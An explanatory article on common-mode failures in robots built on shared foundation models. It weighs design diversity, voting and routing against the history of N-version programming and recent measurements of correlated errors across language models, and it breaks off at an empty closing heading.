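# Using different AI models on robots so that they do not all fail together

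## What is a common-mode failure on a robot, and what is a second model supposed to prevent?

A common-mode failure happens when several machines, or several parts of one machine, fail from a single cause. Nuclear and aircraft engineers have planned against it for decades. It now matters in robotics because many robots run on foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks or robots. Training such a model is expensive and adapting it is much cheaper, so one provider's model can end up in robots of several brands. A flaw in that model may then be present in all of those robots.

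The usual proposal is to use models from other providers, whether on each robot, across a fleet or through the terms of purchase. How much this helps depends on what went wrong and where in the robot the model is used.

### The layers of a robot

Most robot control software comes in layers, and the lower ones run faster. At the top, a planner takes an order, such as emptying a shelf into a crate, and breaks it into steps. The next layer down is the policy, the model that turns what the robot senses into actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the most successful policies so far as deep neural networks that learn from demonstrations to map sensor readings to control targets. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short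 sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the policy runs again.

The joint controller turns those actions into motor commands. *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026) puts a common industrial control loop at about 1 kHz, or a thousand corrections a second, while many VLAs output chunks of actions at a much slower rate. Safety functions constrain the whole system by limiting force and speed, avoiding collisions, and stopping the robot when a person steps into its cell. They enforce bounds that an engineer set in advance and have no information about the task's purpose.

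Robots use foundation models in their upper layers. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds them used to recognise objects and scenes, to plan, and to produce actions directly. Google DeepMind offers separate models for the last two, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 for planning and the VLA Gemini Robotics 1.5 for actions. Robots are starting to use general-purpose models as well. Stanford's Movement Lab paired a robot from the Chinese maker Unitree with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had it clean a kitchen it had never seen, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*. Learned models in the lower layers tend to be small and specialised. Agility Robotics has described a body controller for its humanoid Digit with fewer than a million parameters, while the open VLA OpenVLA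 has seven billion.

This arrangement limits what the lower layers can catch. A physical safety filter, as Kim and colleagues point out, can prevent a collision but cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in the circumstances, while a model that can reason about knives is too slow to enforce anything in real time. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, concluded that foundation models work best when feasibility checks, low-level controllers and safety layers constrain their outputs. That is good advice for a single robot, but some errors from the upper layers will still pass through. If a planner selects the wrong box and the arm moves it smoothly and slowly, no force limit will trip.

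### One flaw in three makers' robots

Suppose a warehouse runs picking robots from three makers, who all adapted their policies from one provider's foundation model. The robots have different arms, grippers and cameras, so the buyer may reasonably believe they are independent. Then a new product arrives in clear plastic tubs. The model handles transparent objects badly, so it detects the shelf behind a tub and treats the space in front as empty. Within a morning, robots of all three brands have swung their grippers into tubs.

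The case is invented, but its commercial arrangement is close to a real one. Jayaraj cites reports that a model from Skild AI will run on Foxconn assembly lines in Houston, and that Skild is also working with the robot makers ABB Robotics and Universal Robots.

The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more components due to a single event or cause, and a common mode failure as one in which they also fail in the same manner. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, has almost the same wording. The distinction rarely matters much for robots on a shared model, because copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways when they see similar scenes. "Common-mode failure" can therefore refer to any case in which several units or channels fail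 together from one shared cause. A channel is one complete path from input to output.

Redundancy is the standard defence against a part that breaks. Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015) defines it as having more than one means of performing a function, and the means need not differ. One of the three makers could run three copies of the model on three processors in its robot, and have the robot act only when two of them agree. If a processor burns out, the robot keeps working. But it still misses the tub, because three copies of the same weights will all output "empty". Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer about software agents rather than robots, notes that this looks exactly like successful checking from the outside. The operator sees three channels in agreement and no alarm.

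Design diversity is redundancy in which engineers have built the channels differently, so that one flaw is less likely to be in all of them. Electropedia's entry for *diverse redundancy* (2015) gives the aim as reducing the likelihood of common cause failures, and nobody in this literature promises to eliminate them. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on self-driving, the benefit depends on how strongly the channels' failures correlate and on whether the channels fail identically when they fail together. If two of three models output "empty" for the tub, the robot moves and hits it. If one outputs "empty" and another outputs a box of the wrong size, all three models may disagree, and a sensible system stops.

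The warehouse example is simpler than real life, because sharing a model makes a shared failure possible but does not guarantee it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks and attacks, reports that weaknesses found on one robot body often fail to transfer to another. Jayaraj makes a similar observation about factories, where a fault on one line often does not generalise to the next. My guess is that errors of sight are more likely to transfer than errors of touch, because grip, friction and stiffness vary from maker to maker, whereas clear plastic is hard to see with any camera.

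A second model can help only if the first model was at fault. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes sorting robot failures by whether they arose in planning, in the data connection, in the match between model and robot body, or in physical execution. If the model predicts the right movement and the gripper slips, the failure lies in execution. A second provider's model would have predicted the same movement, and the gripper would still have slipped.

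### Unavailable, wrong, or tampered with

A shared model can take down a fleet in three quite different ways.

The model can become unavailable. A robot that reaches its planner over a network stops getting plans when the provider has an outage or the line goes down, and so does every other robot that depends on the same provider or line. In the warehouse, the arms stop. This is fail-safe behaviour, meaning that the robot can stop safely after a fault, but not fail-operational behaviour, meaning that it can keep working. Failover, the switch to another model or supplier when the usual one is unavailable, gets the arms moving again. It does not solve the problem with the tubs, because a model that responds promptly with a wrong answer never triggers the switch. The spare needs checking too, because a failure in a backup system may not show until the system is needed, according to the IAEA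 glossary. A standby model that nobody has run since the last change of gripper could have such a failure.

The model can be available but wrong, as with the tubs. Updates add to this risk, because a provider that retrains its model can introduce a new weakness for every customer at about the same time. A differently trained model running alongside may catch the error, but it won't help in an outage if both models depend on the same data centre or network link.

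Someone may also have tampered with the model or its update. Unlike an honest mistake, tampering lets an attacker choose a flaw that ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger. Checking an update's digital signature blocks a forged file, but not a bad update that the provider made and signed in good faith. Kim and colleagues also describe attacks that work through the model's instructions or camera view without changing its files. A second provider is a plausible defence against one doctored update, but a less reliable one against a misleading sign on the wall, which will be in view of every model on the robot.

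### The remedies on offer

Several models can share one robot in four ways. Voting runs several models on the same case and takes the output that enough of them agree on, so two models that detect the tub outvote one that misses it. Routing chooses which model acts at each step. A good router would give clear objects to the model that handles them best, but someone must first find out which model that is. Composition merges the outputs of several policies into one action while they are still generating it. Cross-checking leaves one model in charge while a second model or a conventional monitor approves, flags or blocks its outputs.

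Voting and cross-checking directly address the risk of a wrong model, because both can stop the robot when models disagree. Routing and composition are less obviously safety measures, since a router that chooses badly passes the bad action on. In all four, the models normally depend on the same cameras. If glare hides the tub from those cameras, adding models will not help, because the shared cause of failure is then the sensor rather than a model.

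The warehouse could instead spread its fleet over several suppliers by requiring each brand of robot to run a different provider's model, with one model per robot and no voting. Perhaps a third of the robots would then fail on the tubs, instead of all of them. This limits the size of a failure without making failures rarer. The chance that some part of the fleet fails on a given day may even go up, because any of three models could fail.

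A buyer, including a government, can use procurement rules to get this arrangement without building it. A rule that only counted brands would have missed the problem at the warehouse, which had already bought from three makers. A useful rule has to cover the company that provides the model in each product, and possibly the earlier model that one was built from. The policy π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, starts from a pretrained Google model called PaliGemma, and Gemini Robotics starts from Google's Gemini 2.0, so a buyer who chose both would have two providers but two policies built on Google models.

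### Who has proposed diversity, and whether robots use it

The idea is much older than foundation models. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, traces design diversity to two proposals of the 1970s and 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the versions run side by side. Recovery blocks keep differently written spares of a function for use when the main one fails. Voting among models descends from N-version programming, and cross-checking with a fallback closely resembles recovery blocks. The survey also separates random diversity, in which teams work independently and differences arise by chance, from enforced diversity, in which the versions are made different on purpose. Buying models from two providers gives a customer random diversity, because nobody has told the providers to avoid each other's mistakes.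 The providers may well have trained on much the same data.

In AI research, the argument is known as algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising it. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure the extent to which systems that share components fail the same individuals. This work mostly concerns people, such as applicants whom every employer's software rejects, so it applies to robots only by analogy.

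One of the originators has since become less convinced of the conclusion. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that combining the varied algorithms into one ensemble and using it everywhere can do at least as well as spreading them around, and often does better. In a warehouse, that favours having three models vote on every robot over running a different model on each third of the fleet. But their argument is about how good the decisions are. When the ensemble is wrong, it is wrong on every robot, and a warehouse manager also cares whether the bad decisions all happen in the same hour.

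Some proposals are closer to machinery. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) draws on computing methods for handling components that give arbitrary or even malicious outputs. It recommends taking a majority vote among AI modules of different design, such as a neural network, a decision tree and a rule-based system, because identical copies could all fail the same way. It also accepts much weaker forms of diversity, such as one architecture trained on different subsets of the data. Road vehicles have had the most attention. The 2020 technical notes call for diverse redundancy in self-driving systems with learned components. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes reliability measures for groups of object detectors. It builds on several years of work on N-version machine learning, including a 2024 workshop paper on autonomous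 vehicles.

Companies are known to have deployed mostly plain redundancy, which duplicates the same component. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, an entry in a pattern catalogue from Australia's national science agency, describes identical AI components that cross-check one another, and lists the drawbacks as extra computing and slower decisions. Its examples are Tesla's driving computer, with two chips that must agree, Waymo's duplicate braking, steering and positioning systems, and a Baidu minibus with redundancy from sensors to algorithm modules. Two identical chips running the same network guard well against a broken chip, but if the network fails to detect an obstacle, both chips would miss it.

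Less is documented about robots outside the car industry. Kim and colleagues want safety modules that are separate from the foundation model, which is a form of diversity, but their argument doesn't depend on using several providers. The closest example in use is probably OM1, OpenMind's operating system for humanoids, quadrupeds and other robots. According to The Robot Report, its beta release offered plug-and-play support for models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, and a developer picks the model in a configuration file. This provides most of what failover needs. OM1 also has a mode in which three language models work together to decide what the robot should do, responding within 300 milliseconds in an emergency and within two seconds otherwise. OpenMind presents this mode as a way to solve more complex tasks, and its documentation doesn't describe models from different providers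 voting on or vetoing an action. No maker appears to have publicly described a commercial robot on which models from different providers check one another before the robot moves.

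## Why does adding a separately built version not multiply the failure rates?

Multiplying the failure rates of two programs gives the rate at which they fail together only if their failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely. If two programs from different teams each fail on 1% of cases, independent failures would coincide on 1% of 1%, or one case in ten thousand. The argument for adding a second version usually assumes this independence. Software engineers tested the assumption in the 1980s and found that it did not hold.

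### What a vote gains on paper

Suppose a robot runs three versions that each fail on 1% of cases, and it acts on any output that two of them share. The vote fails when at least two versions fail. If p is the failure rate of one version and the failures are independent, the vote fails with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03%. A single version fails more than 33 times as often.

Now suppose all three versions fail together on 0.2% of cases, which in the warehouse might be the tubs of clear plastic. Each version still fails on 1% of cases in total. The vote fails on all of the shared 0.2%, and chance overlaps among the remaining failures add about 0.02%, so it fails on about 0.22% of cases. That is about 4.6 times less often than a single version, down from 33 times. Testing the versions one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still scores 99%.

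Adding more versions barely helps. If five versions failed independently, a majority of them would fail on about one case in 100,000. When the cases on which all versions fail are included, a majority of five still fails on slightly more than 0.2% of cases. Fifty versions would do hardly any better, because adding versions can never reduce the failure rate to less than a fifth of a single version's.

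### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, of UCLA, proposed N-version programming in 1977. Duplicate hardware had long improved reliability, and running several versions of a program seemed likely to do the same. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, explain why the analogy is weak. Engineers can treat failures of duplicate hardware as independent because parts mostly wear out at different times and are assumed to share no design fault. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults come from the people who wrote it, and a second team reading the same specification may make a similar mistake. Avizienis's approach relied on what he called the "fundamental conjecture" that independent programming efforts would rarely lead to similar errors at the same moment.

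John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the stronger claim of statistical independence and published the result in 1986. According to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, graduate and senior undergraduate students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same requirements. Each program had to make a missile-launch decision that involved 241 yes-or-no conditions. The requirements deliberately left out all algorithms so that the programs could differ as much as possible. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 typical inputs, because a shared set could have removed faults that several programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs, which followed a pattern of use that people at Boeing considered realistic.

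Six of the programs never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on about 9,000. When three programs voted, the average trio failed on about 40 inputs, roughly 17 times fewer than the average single program. But three independent programs with that average failure rate would have lost the vote on only one or two inputs, so the real trios failed more than 20 times as often as multiplying the failure rates predicts. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The paper concluded only that the independence assumption did not hold for this particular program, and that forecasts relying on the assumption may be too optimistic.

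Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, that a problem with a six-page specification left little scope for diversity, and that proper N-version programming requires a strict process with rules to keep the teams apart. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six versions of a flight-control program. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

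Some of the replies are factual. The 27 programs failed less often than the versions in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Some of the programmers worked 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, yet all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote faults that coincided with those of a student who had none. The UCLA specification was longer, at 64 pages, because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, and those requirements probably made the six versions more alike.

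The reply about identical faults matters most for AI models. A voter compares outputs, so it matters whether versions fail on the same inputs. In the 1986 experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs, caused failures on the same inputs. Counting identical faults misses these shared failures. Two neural networks have no lines of code to compare, so a buyer has to look at which cases each one gets wrong.

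Versions also did not fail independently in a later NASA experiment, which Eckhardt and colleagues published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Four universities produced 20 versions by a method close to UCLA's, and the group that ran them on 921,000 inputs included one of the critics, John Kelly. The results were more favorable to voting, though. According to Knight and Leveson, a single version failed on about 0.6% of inputs and a trio on about 0.02%, roughly a 30-fold improvement, compared with about 55-fold if failures had been independent. A departure from independence can therefore reduce the gain from voting by a factor of two or a factor of twenty, and a buyer can't work out the reduction from knowing only that the versions were not independent.

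One of the criticisms applies more strongly to robots than it did to missiles. Mark Joseph, another of Avizienis's former students, complained that Knight and Leveson had counted a failure whenever a majority of versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed and the voter could have noticed. They answered that, by this reasoning, a program that aborted every time would count as perfectly reliable. Eckhardt and Lee made the same conservative choice and assumed that the system had no safe state to fall back on. A warehouse arm usually has one and can stop when its models all disagree. Knight and Leveson's stricter count is right for a robot that cannot safely stop halfway through a task.

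All of this evidence comes from small programs, mostly written by students, as Knight and Leveson acknowledged. They objected to relying on N-version programming for the reliability that aviation requires, in practice no more than one failure in a billion hours. They did not advise against the method altogether, although it would not have been their first choice. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently when the required reliability is this high, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom.

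N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering, partly because N versions cost around N times as much as one. Large language models have lowered that cost. The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many machine-written versions of one specification. If one language model writes them all, the old question of whether the versions share mistakes becomes more pressing.

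### Some cases are hard for everyone

Teams that never met can fail on the same inputs because, according to Eckhardt and Lee, some inputs are harder than others. Imagine a large population of programmers who could each have written a version. For any input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee call this the intensity of coincident errors, which is roughly the input's difficulty. A clear tub has a high θ, and a brown cardboard box has a θ near zero.

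Now choose two programmers at random and run both programs on one input. Since the choice was independent, the chance that both fail on that particular input is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall rate, average over all the inputs, counting each as often as it comes up in use. Writing E for that average and Var for the variance, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread:

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

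P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right of the second line is the result of multiplying the failure rates. The second term is a variance, which cannot be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as the multiplication predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

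Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard case and no chance of failing on the others. Each version then fails on 1% of all cases. Both versions fail on 10% × 10% × 10% of cases, which is 0.1%, compared with the 0.01% that independence would give. The first version fails only on hard cases, so when it has failed, the second version's chance of failing is 10% rather than 1%.

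A two-out-of-three vote in this example fails on 0.28% of cases, which is less than four times better than a single version. No case here makes every possible version fail, so adding versions continues to help, and with five the failure rate falls to about 0.09%. Whether adding versions keeps helping depends on the cases that more than half of the possible versions would get wrong. If 60% of them fail on a case, a single version has a 40% chance of getting it right, but a majority of three has only about a 35% chance. The hardest cases therefore limit how low the vote's failure rate can go. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented populations, the rate can't fall below five failures per million, however many versions vote. In another, seven versions is the best number, and adding more makes the result slightly worse.

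In their mild example, every programmer's version handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and no input makes more than 10% of versions fail. The average version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions. The numbers only illustrate the mathematics, because at the time nobody had data from which to estimate how difficult real inputs were.

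The formula also describes an average over all the pairs that could have been drawn, and a particular pair can do better. If one version fails only on clear tubs and the other only on shiny foil, they never fail together, even if most pairs from the same population do worse. The average is enough to decide whether diversity is a sensible policy in general, but anyone installing two specific models needs to test that pair.

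### Methods that struggle with different cases

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions came from one population working in much the same way. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the calculation to versions that developers produce by deliberately different methods. Each method gets its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes:

P(A and B both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

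The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative when cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so versions built by two different methods may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose again that each method fails on a tenth of the cases in its own hard 10%. If both methods find the same cases hard, the joint rate is 0.1%, and using different methods has gained nothing. If their hard cases are unrelated, 1% of all cases are hard for both and the joint rate is 0.01%, the same as if the methods failed independently. If their hard cases don't overlap at all, the joint rate is zero. In the warehouse, a camera model might have trouble with clear plastic, while a scale under the shelf detects a clear tub easily but misses an empty cardboard box.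 That pair could have a joint rate near zero. Two camera models from different companies are less likely to, since clear plastic is hard for both.

A mixed pair also never fails together more often, on average, than the midpoint between the rates for two versions of method A and two of method B. (This follows from expanding the square of θ_A − θ_B, which is never negative.) So if pairs from either method fail together equally often, mixing the methods cannot hurt and usually helps. If one method is much worse, mixing can hurt. For example, if both methods have the same hard cases but A fails on a tenth of them and B on half, a mixed pair fails together on 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.1% for two versions of A.

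*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* distinguishes random from enforced diversity, and this distinction fits the two calculations quite well. Buying from two providers gives only random diversity, which is closer to Eckhardt and Lee's single population. Choosing a second channel because it handles the first one's bad cases is closer to Littlewood and Miller's calculation. Even then, the benefit depends on a covariance that nobody can work out from a description of the two methods.

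Engineers can also reduce diversity when they make the versions work together. Knight and Leveson observed that real N-version systems almost always needed detailed common designs, because the voter had to compare intermediate results. The experimenters in the UCLA flight-control study concluded that they had limited diversity by specifying part of the logic too tightly.

### The all-wrong rate and the ceiling it sets

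The all-wrong rate is the share of cases on which every model in a group is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) writes this rate as β and shows that if a method always outputs one of the members' answers, as a router or a majority vote does, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, because on an all-wrong case there is no right answer to pick. Chen credits the idea to earlier work by Kuncheva on combining classifiers, where a perfect selector, or "oracle", already appears.

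The ceiling is the highest accuracy possible from choosing among the versions' answers. In the example where a tenth of cases are hard, three versions are all wrong on only 0.01% of cases, so the ceiling is 99.99%. A majority vote reaches 99.72%, because it fails whenever two wrong versions outvote a right one. A router would reach the ceiling if it always knew which version to trust. The four routers that Chen tried on language models captured little or none of the available gain, apparently because it is hard to tell from a question which model will get it right.

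How much a group of models can add also depends on its best member. The largest possible gain is 1 − β minus the accuracy of the best single model, where β is the share of cases that every model gets wrong. If the best model is right on 99% of cases and β is 0.2%, even perfect selection among the models' answers can add at most 0.8 percentage points.

The ceiling doesn't apply to two kinds of system. The first can give an answer that none of its members gave. If one model places a box two centimetres too far left and another two centimetres too far right, their average is correct although both were wrong. The second can decline to act. Stopping doesn't raise accuracy, because it doesn't produce a right answer, but it can delay a robot that would otherwise have collided with something.

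Researchers more often report pairwise error correlation, which measures how strongly two models tend to be wrong on the same cases. For two models, this correlation and the two failure rates determine the all-wrong rate, but Chen proves that pairwise correlations and failure rates are not enough to determine it for three or more. The table shows three invented pools of three models, each tested on 1,000 cases.

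| | Pool A | Pool B | Pool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases each model gets wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cases each pair gets wrong together | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Pairwise error correlation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cases all three get wrong | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Ceiling for any vote or router | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Cases on which a two-out-of-three vote fails | 120 | 80 | 40 |

The three pools have the same accuracy and pairwise correlation. In pool A, some model is always right, so a perfect router would never make a mistake. A majority vote still fails on 12% of cases, more than a single model does, because the errors come in pairs that outvote the one correct model. In pool C, the models fail either one at a time, which the vote corrects, or all together, which no vote or router can correct. The vote there is right on 96% of cases, the same as a perfect router. This is the highest vote accuracy of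 the three pools, even though a perfect router would do worse in pool C than in the other two.

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the chance of common errors varies from input to input. Researchers today usually estimate how often all the models are wrong together by assuming a statistical pattern that connects this rate to the pairwise figures. When Chen tried this on 67 current language models, the estimate for one set of mathematics problems was less than half the measured rate of about 5%. Counting the all-wrong cases directly avoids the assumption, but it takes a large test set because such cases are rare in a good group of models.

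## Do models from different providers make different mistakes?

Models from different providers make partly different mistakes, but they fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Most of the evidence is about language models, because public leaderboards record the answers of hundreds of them to the same questions. Researchers have only started to collect comparable data on robot policies.

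### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

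When a system takes a majority vote among models, whether they make different mistakes matters as much as how often they are wrong, because two wrong models can outvote a correct one only if they give the same answer.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only one of the two leaderboards that lists architectures consistently. Accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the increase was about 13.5 points for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, roughly six times the effect of coming from the same company. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added only about 5 points,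 slightly less than coming from the same company did.

Company names can also mislead a buyer into treating two models as independent when they give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of Helm questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

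The same group simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of those rejected may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% does not measure shared error alone.

All of these measurements have that problem, since models can fail together just because a question is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which gives every question a difficulty and every model an ability. They then looked for correlation between models that difficulty and ability could not explain. On Helm most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. On Hugging Face some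 remained, and the models clustered by developer and model family rather than by the subjects they were good at.

Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the Helm models are independent, because even OpenAI's models looked unrelated when analysed alone. The method treated any question that all of OpenAI's models missed as hard. The correlation reappeared once the researchers added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

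In the warehouse, the gripper hits the tub whatever made the models miss it, but the cause affects the remedy. Eckhardt and Lee's formula already counts uneven difficulty as a reason for versions to fail together. If two models miss the tub because they learned from the same pictures, a model trained on different ones may detect it. If clear plastic is hard for any model that works from a camera image, another provider's camera model will probably miss it too.

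*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) partly corrects for this by adjusting for wrong answers that are more likely than others for every model. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, average agreement for groups of model pairs ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible. That is well above chance but much less dramatic than 60% against 33%. Part of this excess may still come from difficulty, because the baseline does not account for some questions being harder for every model.

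### Questions that every model gets wrong

In a single-author preprint from the company KAIKAKU, Chen counted the questions that every model got wrong. All 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. That is 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. On a harder mathematics set, every model missed the same 13 of 298 questions, and on programming problems, 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63.

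These counts are small, and marking errors could inflate them. A question with a faulty answer key looks like one that no model can solve. Chen used automatic marking, and an earlier version of it had misstated one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Still, correcting a few questions would not bring the joint failure rate close to the rate expected if 67 models failed independently, which is effectively zero.

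Choosing models from different providers reduces shared mistakes only modestly. In a pool of 15 models from nine providers, the average error correlation on a mix of mostly easy question sets was 0.528 between models from the same provider and 0.459 between models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380. Using a different model instead of a second copy of the same one helps much more. In a separate comparison, repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy had 0.42.

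Chen found it difficult to use the remaining diversity. On the easier mix, the best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect router, which would always choose the best model for each question, would have reached 96.7%. The best of Chen's four routers closed about 9% of that gap, with a margin of error that included zero. Another router, which used a language model to choose, sent every question to the strongest model.

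Across all 455 possible trios from the 15 models, majority voting was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on the easier mix and 10 points less accurate on the harder set, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were of similar quality, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points. A robot maker who adds two clearly worse models for variety could end up with a worse robot.

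### Forecasts and machine-written programs

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated probabilities for 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, with individual pairs between 0.74 and 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions whose outcomes the models seemed likely to have seen in training. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and describes the three models as effectively "a single oracle with noise".

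Spiro's error correlation of 0.77 is not evidence that three providers have built nearly the same model, and it does not carry over to robots. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome set at 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome, which makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If three forecasters each picked a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Spiro's models were much better than random, though, and they do share a tendency to overestimate how likely events are.

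Work on machine-written code is closer to the N-version experiments. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests, ran the rest on further tests, and simulated majority votes. A program or a vote counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test.

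The main measure is the share of the expected gain that voting achieves. If independent failures would have raised reliability by ten percentage points and the vote raises it by four, the vote achieves 0.4 of the expected gain. Votes among three programs achieved 0.43 and votes among five achieved 0.44. Reliability rose from 88% for a single program to 90% with three and 91% with five. When all the programs came from one model, the shares fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and varying the prompt barely helped.

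A vote can look better by this measure than by a ratio of failure rates. Knight and Leveson's trios achieved roughly 94% of the possible gain, even though they failed more than 20 times as often as expected if their failures were independent. The 0.43 suggests a much weaker vote than theirs, although the two studies count failures differently, since Knight and Leveson counted failures on single inputs.

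The choice of models mattered a great deal. Programs from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap in failures, and mixing them achieved 0.59 of the gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. As in Chen's trios, the best single model was hard to beat. The most reliable combination paired two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, and reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%.

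Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Failures that look different can therefore have the same cause. In the 1986 experiment, by contrast, faults that looked unrelated caused failures on the same inputs. So if two robots drop a box in different ways, they may share one fault, or they may have different faults that the same situation triggers.

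Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The average overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, but this exaggerates the change because the score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge tests. Converted to a correlation, the overlap rose from roughly 0.7 to just under 0.8. Even this smaller rise is unwelcome, because robot makers most want a second opinion in unusual cases.

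This study's results for strong models differ from those of Kim, Garg and colleagues. On the leaderboards, more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong. In the code study, stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models shared. The leaderboard study counted identical wrong answers, while the code study counted failures on the same test and left out the largest models. A buyer therefore can't assume that better models will make either more similar or less similar mistakes.

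### Parts that robot policies share

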